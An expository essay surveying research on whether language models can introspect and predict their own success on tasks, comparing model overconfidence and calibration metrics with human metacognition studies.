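# Language models' knowledge of themselves: why it falls short of human introspection, and whether reinforcement learning can teach models to predict their own capabilities

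## What does it mean for a language model to know itself?

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, basing each piece on the text before it. Companies build these models into assistants and into agents that carry out multi-step tasks by running commands, editing files and reading the results. Anyone who gives an agent a task would like to know beforehand whether the agent will succeed, and the easiest way to find out is to ask the model.

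*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model estimating whether a coding agent will succeed. An engineer wants to fix an error in a login service. Before the agent writes any code, the model estimates a 72% chance of success, reasoning that the problem is clear and the fix follows patterns already in the program. The estimate rises to 78% partway through the work and 92% once the fix is finished. Another run of the model, instructed to look for bugs, still gives 85%, but the fix fails. The four estimates came from separate runs of the same model that did the coding, not from one continuous conversation.

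In *Blind Spots* (2026), models forecast their chances of success on command-line tasks before taking any action. Every model was overconfident, which is the usual error. Their average forecasts exceeded their actual success rates by 13 to 41 percentage points.

Results like these can't show that language models know themselves less well than people do, because they include no human participants. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) also found that every model they tested was overconfident, but they caution that they had no human results for comparison. They cite an earlier study by Cash and colleagues in which models distinguished questions they would get right from those they would get wrong about as well as people did, or better.

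One proposal is to have a model forecast its result on a task, attempt the task, and receive a reward when the two agree. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) recounts a more ambitious proposal from 2023, when Long argued that nothing inherent in language models rules out introspection and proposed training them for it. Whether rewarding good forecasts would produce good forecasts is a separate question from whether it would produce introspection.

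*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives a textbook account of how developers train a model. In pretraining, which comes first, the model works through a body of text that can run to trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), most of it by human authors, and predicts the next token at each position. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the true next token more probable. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant or agent. In supervised fine-tuning, one form of post-training, the model learns to reproduce target answers supplied by developers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and those that receive more reward become more likely. The reward may come from a second model that imitates human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from a checker that returns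 +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for checkable tasks, compares each output's reward with the average reward for a group of outputs to the same prompt.

### Introspection, self-modelling and capability prediction

Writers on the subject often treat introspection, self-modelling and capability prediction as the same thing. Introspection is learning about one's own states directly from those states, rather than from outside evidence or general knowledge. Self-modelling is correctly answering questions about one's own behaviour, however one arrives at the answers. Capability prediction is stating, before attempting a task, how likely one is to succeed.

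Introspection is a way of reaching an answer, while self-modelling and capability prediction cover answers however the model reaches them. Capability prediction is self-modelling about whether the model will succeed at a task. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) presents a benchmark with a wider range of questions, such as whether a certain edit to a prompt would change the model's final answer. The researchers can check the model's reply by making the edit. A correct reply earns credit whether the model examined its own workings or guessed from what it had read about models.

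A model can predict its own failure without introspection. Kaddour and colleagues drew their tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs that change an average of 107 lines across about four files, and they put the success rate of leading models on it at 23% to 44%. Suppose a model learned those facts from its training text. It could forecast a 30% chance of success on such a repair and usually be right to expect failure. Its forecast would be based on how leading models perform in general, so a person or another model who knew the benchmark results could make the same one.

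*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) offers a way to separate this general knowledge from knowledge of one particular model. When models answer whether they would behave in some way, their raw rates of agreement correlate strongly with one another, so a forecaster who knows what a typical language model does can predict any of them fairly well. The researchers therefore trained models to predict the acquiescence gap, which is how much more often a model affirms a behaviour when affirming it means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". These gaps hardly correlate across models, so predicting them accurately requires information about the individual model. But that information need not come from inside the model, since a model that had seen a record of its own past answers could extrapolate from it, as could anyone else who had read it.

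### What counts as introspection?

Introspection has competing definitions, and only some of them would include today's models. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a deliberately "lightweight" definition. They count a model's report about itself as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

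Comșa and Shanahan discuss two examples. In the first, they asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The model listed six steps and claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing. They reject this report as introspection because it most likely came from the many human accounts of writing in the training text. In the second, they asked Gemini 1.0 Pro whether its sampling temperature, which controls how random its choice of tokens is, was high or low. The user sets the temperature for each conversation, so the model can't learn its value from the training text. When the temperature was low, the model observed that its recent responses had been consistent and not very creative, and concluded that its temperature was "relatively low". Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection,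 because the answer was correct and the temperature had helped produce the style from which the model inferred it.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) holds that introspection requires privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that an outside observer with the same behavioural data cannot. More exactly, the model's process for learning about itself must be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. An accurate report caused by the state it describes is not enough. If an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake, the person can correctly report a fever, but hardly anyone would call this introspection.

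They also reran the temperature example on four newer models, across the full range of permitted settings. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, and a low one when it asked for a "factual" sentence. The models were judging a sentence that anyone could read, using general knowledge of what high-temperature text looks like. I find it hard to see the benefit of counting this as introspection, as the lightweight definition does.

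 A stranger who reads the sentence can do the same.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines the stricter requirement in a way that is easier to test. A model has strict privileged access to a quantity if it can reliably recover that quantity from its internal states, but an observer who knows only its input and output texts cannot. The paper compares this to hunger, which you can feel without watching yourself but other people must infer from your face or words. The usual experiment tests whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model can. Researchers still disagree about whether models have such access, as *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) notes.

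According to *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, a forum essay that compares the definitions, Lindsey also requires that the link between state and report run inside the model and that the model represent the state to itself. The temperature reports fail the first condition because the link passes through text already in the model's context. Lindsey nonetheless concludes, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), that current models have at least a "limited, functional form" of introspective awareness. He tested this by planting representations inside models and checking whether the models' reports changed accordingly.

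One philosophical objection would rule out introspection in current models even if their reports about themselves were reliable. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, argues that introspection takes time and so needs a subject who persists through it. In her account, the turns of a conversation are connected by a transcript that the system rereads at every step. Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, she holds that a person's persistence consists in memories, beliefs and desires causing later ones in the right way, and she denies that an external record can connect them like this.

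She offers a second argument for readers who accept that a subject could exist for only one pass of computation. A person who feels hungry may be mistaken, but can't sensibly wonder, "Someone is hungry, but is it me?" When a model infers a temperature from a passage of text, the inference leaves open whose passage it was. This argument depends on the evidence being public, so it might not apply to a model with privileged access. The argument from persistence depends on a theory of persons, and no score on a forecasting test could settle it.

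We can test whether a model predicts its own capabilities correctly without first deciding what it means for a model to know itself. In the login service case, the runs that made the forecasts shared no continuous stream of thought with the run that wrote the code. The forecasts were still about what an agent built on the same model would achieve, and they were wrong.

### Confidence before and after an attempt

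A model can state its confidence at different moments, and the moment changes what the number measures. Barkan and colleagues call an estimate "in-advance" if it precedes the attempt and "after-the-fact" if the model already has an answer to judge. Kaddour and colleagues write both as one conditional probability:

P(an agent built on model M succeeds at task t, given information I)

Before the attempt, the information *I* includes the task description and, in the experiments, access to the program, which the model can read but not run or change. After the attempt, *I* also includes the proposed repair.

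A model's estimate of its own success doesn't always improve with more information. In one task, which involved a dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser, the model estimated a 45% chance of success before its attempt. It identified the main risk, which was that it would have to know the exact name of a setting without being able to look it up. After reading the finished code, which looked sensible, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the code failed. An estimate made at that point is largely a review of the work, which any competent reviewer could attempt.

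A model can avoid a bad attempt only if it estimates its chance of success in advance. In one experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models contracts that paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code. To maximize average profit, a model should accept only when its chance of success is above 50%, so overestimating that chance can lead it to accept contracts that lose money on average. Reasoning models, which produce hidden reasoning before they reply, could solve a short task in that reasoning before giving their forecast. The researchers therefore set the allowance for hidden reasoning to zero for short tasks.

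### How to score a forecast

Verbalised confidence is the probability, stated by the model in words or numbers, that it is right or will succeed. Two properties make such probabilities useful. Calibration means that stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so a calibrated model succeeds at about 70% of the tasks it gives a 70% chance. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to tasks the model will succeed at than to tasks it will fail. The invented figures below show how a model can have one property without the other.

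| Task | Outcome | Overconfident forecaster | Same forecasts, 30 points lower | Always the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 95% | 65% | 50% |
| 2 | Success | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | Failure | 85% | 55% | 50% |
| 4 | Success | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | Failure | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| 6 | Failure | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| **Average** | 50% succeed | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| **AUROC** | | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
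| **Brier score** | | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

AUROC measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Three successes and three failures make nine pairs of one success and one failure. The overconfident forecaster ranks eight of them correctly, so its AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Its only error is on tasks 3 and 4, where it gave the failure 85% and the success 80%. Subtracting 30 percentage points from every forecast doesn't change their order, so the AUROC stays the same.

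The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), averaged over the tasks. Lower scores are better. For the overconfident forecaster, task 3 contributes 0.85² = 0.72 to this average before dividing by the number of tasks, while task 1 contributes almost nothing. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the true probability. This makes it a natural candidate for a training reward.

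The last column shows a forecaster who knows that half the tasks succeed and says 50% every time. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, since exactly half of the tasks rated at 50% succeeded. Their discrimination is no better than chance, because every pair is a tie and a tie counts as half. They don't help decide which tasks to hand over, yet they earn a better Brier score than those of the overconfident forecaster, who ranks the tasks well.

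Real models can have the same problem. In experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35% of tasks, and its advance forecasts had an AUROC of 0.62 and a Brier score of 0.33. Predicting 35% for every task would have earned a better Brier score of 0.23 (0.35 × 0.65). This kind of miscalibration is also easier to correct from outside the model than poor ranking is. When the researchers applied a standard statistical correction, fitted to the observed results, to the same model's after-the-fact estimates, they removed nearly all of the calibration error. Such a correction rescales the estimates without improving their order. To rank tasks better, a forecaster needs to know more about the tasks or about the model that will attempt them.

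## How well do people know their own minds and abilities?

The claim that language models know themselves less well than people do depends on how well people know themselves, which varies with the kind of self-knowledge. People explain their own choices badly and often misjudge what they will do and how skilled they are. They are better at sensing whether they know the answer to a particular question. Psychologists have studied how people monitor and control their own thinking, which they call metacognition, for decades.

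### Explaining one's own choices

The best-known evidence against human introspection comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one experiment, 52 shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the pair they thought was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave position as a reason. When interviewers asked whether position had mattered, virtually all of the shoppers said it hadn't.

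In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later did a word association task that included naming a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of related answers, such as the brand Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it. When the researchers asked about the pairs directly, about a third of the students agreed that the words had probably affected them, but these reports didn't match the pairs' actual influence. For some answers nobody reported an effect, and for at least one, the number of students who reported an effect was more than twice the number the pairs had probably influenced.

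Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain a choice by asking themselves what would plausibly cause it, not by observing the process behind it. An experiment supports this explanation. In it, 152 students rated the emotional impact of a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib, which made no detectable difference to the ratings. Yet 86% of the students who had read the description said that it had increased the impact. Students whose copies lacked it saw it afterwards and predicted almost exactly the same effect. Having read the full scene gave the first group no advantage over people who were guessing, so their reports show no sign of privileged access to their own minds.

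The same theory explains why people are often right about their reasons. If the real cause is easy to notice and seems plausible, people will name it, and so will an observer who shares their assumptions. In such cases, people would be modelling themselves correctly without introspection.

Psychologists have also found that people sometimes explain choices they never made. In a 2005 experiment on "choice blindness", Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they gave reasons for the choice, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

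Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Other psychologists objected that the paper never defines the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and a reanalysis of Nisbett and Bellows's related experiment found evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes. Ericsson and Simon defended a different kind of verbal report, arguing that people can say what they are attending to while they work on a problem, whereas asking them afterwards for their reasons encourages guessing. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats this dispute as typical of how polarised psychologists had become about introspection.

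The evidence also concerns only the process that leads to a judgement. A shopper who can't say why she prefers the right-most stockings still knows that she prefers them. But people can misremember their attitudes too. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had freely chosen to do so moved towards the position in the essay. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion as the old one.

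### Predicting one's own behaviour and ability

People can predict what they will do without knowing why, but they also make systematic errors in these predictions. Latané and Darley found in many experiments that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses are present. According to Nisbett and Wilson, Latané and Darley then described the experiments to new participants and asked how they and others would behave. These participants agreed that the presence of other people would make no difference, applying the same wrong theory to themselves as to others.

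People sometimes predict others' behavior better than their own. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), Epley and Dunning asked students whether they would buy a flower in a coming charity sale. Of the students, 83% said they would, and on average they expected 56% of their fellow students to buy one. Only 43% did. The students would have made better forecasts if they had treated themselves as typical members of the group. A language model would be using this strategy if it forecast its own results from what it had read about other models.

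People are not much better at judging their own skill. In *Flawed Self-Assessment* (2004), Dunning, Heath and Suls reviewed research on health, education and work, and found that people's ratings of their own skill correlate only weakly or moderately with their performance. Other people sometimes predict a person's results more accurately than the person does. So when a model misjudges its general level of ability, it is failing at something people don't do reliably either.

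### Sensing whether one knows the answer

People do better when they judge one question at a time. In 1965 Hart asked people general knowledge questions and, when they couldn't recall an answer, asked whether they felt they would recognise it. He then gave them a multiple-choice test. They picked the right answer more often when they had reported this feeling of knowing. This task resembles capability prediction more closely than the stocking experiment does, because the forecast comes before the attempt.

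People's confidence after answering also tends to rise and fall with their accuracy from one trial to the next, according to Fleming's 2024 review. Fleming and Lau set out the standard ways of measuring this relationship in 2014, including AUROC.

People can base their confidence on three kinds of cue, according to a scheme from the psychologist Asher Koriat that Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) use in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*. The first is the task itself, since some words are hard to memorise. The second is the circumstances, since the last word on a list is easier to recall than one from the middle. The third, which Koriat calls mnemonic, is the experience of doing the task, such as how quickly an answer came to mind. Mnemonic cues are the best candidate for human introspection in this field, because an observer who sees only the question and the answer doesn't have them.

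Human confidence is still badly calibrated in many settings. People are usually overconfident on hard tasks and often underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, favour a simple statistical explanation. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so when a task gets harder, accuracy falls further than confidence does. This produces overconfidence on hard tasks even without any bias towards a flattering view of oneself, and the explanation would apply equally to a machine.

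### People and chatbots on the same tasks

Cash and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gave people and chatbots the same five tasks between late 2023 and March 2025. The first two tasks were to predict events in the outside world. In the first, about 50 people a week, 502 in all, forecast the results of American football games and rated their confidence in each forecast. ChatGPT and Google's Bard did the same once a week. People got 60.6% of the games right and estimated 58.7%. ChatGPT got 66.4% right and estimated 67.1%, while Bard got 56.7% right and estimated 65.7%. In the second task, 106 people predicted the winners of nine Oscars, and the researchers ran each chatbot 15 times. People averaged 3.65 correct and estimated 4.29. Gemini, Bard's successor, averaged 6.13 correct and also estimated 6.13.

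The other three tasks tested participants' skills or knowledge. In a drawing game, 164 people and two chatbots tried to identify 20 rough sketches, each drawn by an amateur artist in 20 seconds. The second task had 22 trivia questions, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players had hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. The third had 30 questions about an unnamed university, based on data that nobody could look up. Each of these two quizzes had 110 human participants, and the researchers ran each chatbot 100 times. All participants had a short practice round with feedback, predicted their score, completed the task without feedback and then estimated how they had done.

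| Task and participant | Correct | Predicted before | Estimated after | AUROC (average per participant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20 sketches** | | | | |
| People | 12.38 | 13.10 | 12.87 | 0.83 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.50 | 13.23 | 16.07 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.93 | 10.03 | 14.40 | 0.83 |
| **22 trivia questions** | | | | |
| People | 11.52 | 11.15 | 9.69 | 0.55 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.81 | 17.14 | 17.21 | 0.60 |
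| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.82 | 14.76 | 16.47 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.16 | 14.11 | 15.06 | 0.66 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.16 | 14.76 | 13.69 | 0.57 |
| **30 university questions** | | | | |
| People | 15.45 | 17.96 | 16.72 | 0.57 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 16.30 | 22.69 | 22.92 | 0.55 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 16.68 | 17.75 | 20.24 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.28 | 18.94 | 20.26 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.10 | 18.04 | 17.48 | 0.53 |

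In Bittel's article *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Cash says that Gemini was "really bad at playing Pictionary" but "didn't know that it was bad". In the drawing game, it identified fewer than one of the 20 sketches on average. It had predicted that it would identify about ten, even though it had just seen feedback on five practice drawings, and afterward it estimated that it had identified 14.40.

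Yet Gemini tended to be more confident in its few correct guesses than in its wrong ones, and its average AUROC equalled that of people. Cash and colleagues warn against relying on that figure, because they had to exclude 11 of the 30 runs for having no correct guesses. Still, it suggests that a model can be very wrong about its total score and have some ability to tell which of its guesses are better.

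Group averages can hide large individual errors. In the trivia game, people predicted an average score of 11.15, very close to the true average of 11.52, because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. The typical person was off by 3.51 questions. To avoid this cancelling, Cash and colleagues compared the average size of participants' errors, regardless of direction. Chatbots had smaller errors than people in 13 of 24 comparisons, similar errors in four and larger errors in seven. The two Claude models had smaller errors than people every time, though one of those differences was only marginally significant.

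On discrimination, chatbots did better than people in ten of 28 comparisons, equally well in 14 and worse in four. Half of the comparisons calculated one AUROC from everyone's pooled answers, and the other half averaged the AUROCs of individual participants. Pooling puts people at a disadvantage because some are more cautious than others. If one person gives 60% to her right answers and another gives 80% to his wrong ones, each may rank their own answers perfectly, but the pool ranks his wrong answers above her right ones. Repeated runs of one chatbot are more alike than people are, so pooling should lower the chatbot's AUROC less. In the 14 comparisons that averaged individual AUROCs, chatbots did better in four, equally well in six and worse in four.

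Another weakness of AUROC as a measure of self-knowledge is that it depends partly on how well participants do the task, as *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* acknowledges. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) warns that two agents may differ in discrimination only because they differ in ability at the task. The fairest comparison is therefore between participants with similar scores. In the drawing game, people and ChatGPT-4 scored about the same, with 12.38 and 12.50 sketches correct. ChatGPT predicted its score with a smaller typical error (1.47 sketches, against 2.95 for people), but people were somewhat better at telling their right guesses from their wrong ones (an average AUROC of 0.83, against 0.77 for ChatGPT).

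### Learning from an attempt

People had their clearest advantage after the drawing game. The typical human error fell from 2.95 sketches before the game to 2.36 afterwards, although nobody had told the participants which guesses were right. ChatGPT's error rose from 1.47 to 3.67. Cash and colleagues suggest that people had felt themselves struggle with some sketches and adjusted their estimates, and that chatbots lack such memory cues.

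The results don't fully support that explanation, because the effect depends on the task and the model. People's improvement on the university questions was only marginally significant. In the trivia game their errors didn't shrink, and they became so pessimistic that they estimated a score below 11, which they could expect to get by tossing a coin. Among the chatbots, Gemini's estimates became less accurate in all three games and ChatGPT's in two, but Haiku's became more accurate in both games it played.

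ChatGPT and Gemini failed to learn from the attempt, but at least one language model of the time, Haiku, did adjust its estimate in the trivia game. It predicted 14.76 correct answers, scored 13.16 and then estimated 13.69. This is close to the typical human pattern that Cash describes in Bittel's article about the study, published by Carnegie Mellon, in which someone predicts 18 correct answers, gets 15 and afterwards estimates about 16. The article puts the contrast between humans and models more strongly, reporting that only the humans seemed able to adjust their expectations.

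The study provides limited evidence about models in general. Repeated conversations with one chatbot aren't independent, as the 110 people were, so 100 runs provide less evidence than 100 people would. The researchers also compared members of the public with products good enough for companies to release, and they note that experts might be a fairer match.

### Monitoring one's own reasoning

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) compares recordings of people thinking aloud with the written reasoning of 18 models on the same problems. The researchers looked in both for signs of mental operations, including metacognitive ones such as noticing the limits of one's knowledge, choosing a strategy and checking progress.

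People spent more of their reasoning on how to approach the problem than the models did. They also moved to abstract ideas sooner, which made their reasoning much shorter. The models could reason in most of the same ways but often didn't when it would have helped. On loosely structured problems, where a wider range of strategies would have been useful, the models narrowed theirs, and they often rechecked claims they had already verified. Prompting models to use the kinds of reasoning associated with success improved performance in some cases and worsened it in others.

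This is direct evidence that people are better than models at managing their thinking, which is a different skill from predicting success. A model that never writes "I may be out of my depth here" could still give an accurate probability of success when asked, and one that writes it often could be wrong about which problems it applies to. The human and model records also differ, because people speaking aloud leave out much of what they think, while a reasoning model's text is part of how it solves the problem.

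*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reviews the wider literature and finds both similarities and differences between people and models. It reports that both tend towards overconfidence and can achieve similar discrimination on the same task, but its source is an earlier version of the study by Cash and colleagues, so this isn't independent confirmation. The review also describes a possible similarity in how confidence arises. One way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and see how often its answers agree. Koriat has proposed that human certainty similarly comes from agreement among the candidate answers a person generates internally.

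Steyvers and Peters cite work by Belém and colleagues that found a difference in how people and models interpret uncertain statements. When a speaker says that something is "probably" true, the listener should judge how sure the speaker is, regardless of what the listener believes. Models matched people reasonably well when translating such words into numbers, but they mixed their own beliefs with the speaker's more than people did. Separating one's own beliefs from someone else's is related to self-knowledge, but isn't a test of it.

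Steyvers and Peters also suggest that people and models are built differently. Many psychologists think that human confidence depends on a second representation, in which the brain evaluates the one that produced the answer. Language models may not form this second representation unless a prompt makes them. The behavioural comparisons don't show whether this hypothesis is correct.

### How much of the claim has anyone measured?

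In studies, people have adjusted better than some chatbots after an attempt, and have managed their reasoning better than the models of 2025. Researchers haven't found that people are generally better at stating confidence. The claim that models are weaker introspectors is harder to test, because none of these studies gave people and models the same test of privileged access. Cash and colleagues point out that similar results needn't come from similar processes. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that people often consider metacognition missing from current AI systems. But even where people did better, as in the drawing game, the scores can't show whether they used introspection.

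People and models also share some failures. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they were 88% confident on average but right on only 79% of questions, and that they showed the same hard-easy effect as people. Cash and colleagues found that people and ChatGPT were most overconfident on largely the same words in the drawing game, with a correlation of 0.91, but they found no such relationship in the trivia game.

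The failure that people and models share makes the human standard less impressive, but it doesn't excuse the overconfident forecasts about coding agents described earlier, because no person or model in the comparisons above had to forecast success on such long technical jobs. A professional programmer who knows a codebase might predict her success at repairing it much better than a member of the public predicts a trivia score, or she might be as overconfident as the agents.

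The models in these comparisons are also old by the standards of the field. Cash and colleagues finished collecting data in March 2025, using the free version of each chatbot. More recent studies have tended not to include human participants. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested models as recent as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that a model's confidence matched other models' performance about as well as its own. Because they tested only models, their result can't show whether a person's confidence matches their own performance better than a stranger's.

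## How accurately do models predict whether they will succeed?

Language models with no special training in self-prediction usually overestimate their chances of success. Most still predict somewhat better than chance which tasks they are more likely to fail. Barkan and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence for both findings. They ran two experiments on short programming problems and one on long repairs to real software, using models from Meta's Llama family, OpenAI and Anthropic.

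### Forecasts before a short task

The first experiment used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python problems. The researchers showed the model each problem, told it not to write a solution, and asked how likely it was to solve the problem in one attempt. They also warned the model that failing a problem it had claimed it could solve would be "a very costly mistake". The model attempted the problem in a separate conversation.

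Every model predicted more successes than it achieved. Most still ranked the problems better than chance, with AUROC scores above 0.5. Barkan and colleagues describe these scores as comparable to those of the chatbots Cash and colleagues studied, which had averages from 0.53 to 0.83 across three games.

Larger and newer models were generally no better at ranking. The researchers ordered the models in each family by their average score on four standard tests of ability. In the Llama and GPT families, neither overconfidence nor AUROC followed any trend. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell with each more capable model and AUROC tended to rise. But the Claude models started with a low AUROC, and most still had a lower one than several Llama and GPT models, so part of their improvement only brought them closer to the other families.

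Since AUROC depends partly on ability at the task, a flat trend doesn't prove that self-knowledge has stopped improving. The problems that a stronger model still fails may be harder to recognize as difficult in advance. One measure that tries to allow for this, the M-ratio, shows how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, relative to what would be expected from its ability at the task. When *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* compared four models, AUROC and the M-ratio ranked them in opposite orders.

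Another way to estimate a model's confidence is to use the probabilities it assigns to its own tokens as it writes, instead of the confidence it states. This works poorly for code, where a program can be fluent and ordinary but still do the wrong thing. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that models gave high average probabilities to the tokens of both working and failing programs. On BigCodeBench, two models, CodeLlama and QwenCoder, gave higher average probabilities to the tokens of their failing programs than to those of their working ones.

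### Accepting or declining work

Barkan and colleagues' second experiment tested whether models use their forecasts to make good decisions. Each model received nine of the $1 contracts described earlier, one after another. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result. All of this stayed in the conversation, and Barkan and colleagues instructed the model to treat any contract it had accepted and failed as a sign of overconfidence.

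The researchers built 512 sequences, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable problems, so half of the contracts were solvable. A model that accepted all of them or none of them would make no profit on average, and a perfect forecaster would make 50 cents per contract. The solvable problems came from 271 that all the models had solved, and the unsolvable ones from 193 that all had failed. The researchers replaced some problems for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later.

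GPT-4.1 learned almost nothing from its failures. Its forecasts and acceptance rate hardly changed, and its average profit stayed close to zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of them, the rate a perfect forecaster would have, and its profits rose. Its AUROC didn't improve, but its forecasts already ranked the problems better than chance, so when it became more selective it avoided more failures than successes.

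The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable. More capable models tended to learn more from experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models were still overconfident at the ninth contract, with average forecasts above 50%.

The models' decisions were roughly rational given these inflated forecasts. To show this, Barkan and colleagues looked for a chance of success above which a model accepts and below which it declines. They let this threshold vary with how much the model had already won or lost. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all of the models' decisions.

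The researchers then used the thresholds to work out how much each model valued money. If a model has won *w* dollars and its forecast *p* is exactly at its threshold, accepting and declining should be equally attractive:

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Here *u* is the model's utility, meaning how much it values a given total. Suppose a model that has won nothing accepts only if its forecast is above 70%. Setting u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1 gives 0.7 + 0.3 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) is about −2.33. The model treats losing a dollar as more than twice as bad as winning a dollar is good. Repeating the calculation for other totals gives the whole utility function. For every model, utility rose with profit, as it should for a rational agent.

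Every model was also risk-averse. Despite instructions to maximise profit, each required better than even odds before accepting. This caution partly offset overconfidence, and it explains how a small fall in a model's forecasts could cause a large fall in acceptances. If a model's threshold is 80%, lowering a forecast from 85% to 75% turns an acceptance into a refusal.

The contracts test decisions better than they test self-knowledge. Nearly all the problems had been solved by every model or failed by every model, so a model could choose well by judging how hard a problem is for language models in general, without knowing anything about its own strengths.

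### Forecasts during a long task

Barkan and colleagues' third experiment used 499 multi-step repairs from SWE-bench Verified. They tested five OpenAI models and five Claude models. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command. It gave a forecast after every call and again after submitting its work.

Most of the models' forecasts did not improve as the models learned more about the task, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, was the only one that became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, ranked the tasks significantly better after finishing them than after the first call.

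The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the task and later fell below its starting point. At first, their confidence grew quickly on the tasks they would complete, which separated these from the failures. It then slowly grew on the failures too, and the difference shrank. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and some did worse. The first two experiments couldn't show whether hidden reasoning would help, because they were run with it switched off.

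Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence usually fell as the work progressed. They stopped coding agents a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each of 100 repairs from SWE-bench Pro, and asked a separate run of the same model to estimate the chance of success. The table gives the average estimate at each point, followed by the AUROC.

| Model | Actual success rate | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | Finished repair |
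|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% (0.53) | 63% (0.51) | 47% (0.53) | 73% (0.58) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% (0.49) | 80% (0.64) | 67% (0.64) | 77% (0.51) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% (0.62) | 37% (0.52) | 17% (0.52) | 61% (0.55) |

In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the agent doing the work made the forecast, while in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, the forecast came from a fresh run that read a record of the work and was prompted to look for signs of confusion. An agent may be more optimistic about an approach it has just chosen than a reader who is looking for trouble. But the studies also used different models and tasks, so comparing them can't show which difference affected the forecasts.

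The estimates also depend on what the model reads. Claude Opus 4.5 put the chance of success at 17% on average when it read work that was three quarters done, but at 61% when it read the finished repairs. The tasks and their actual success rate were the same in both cases.

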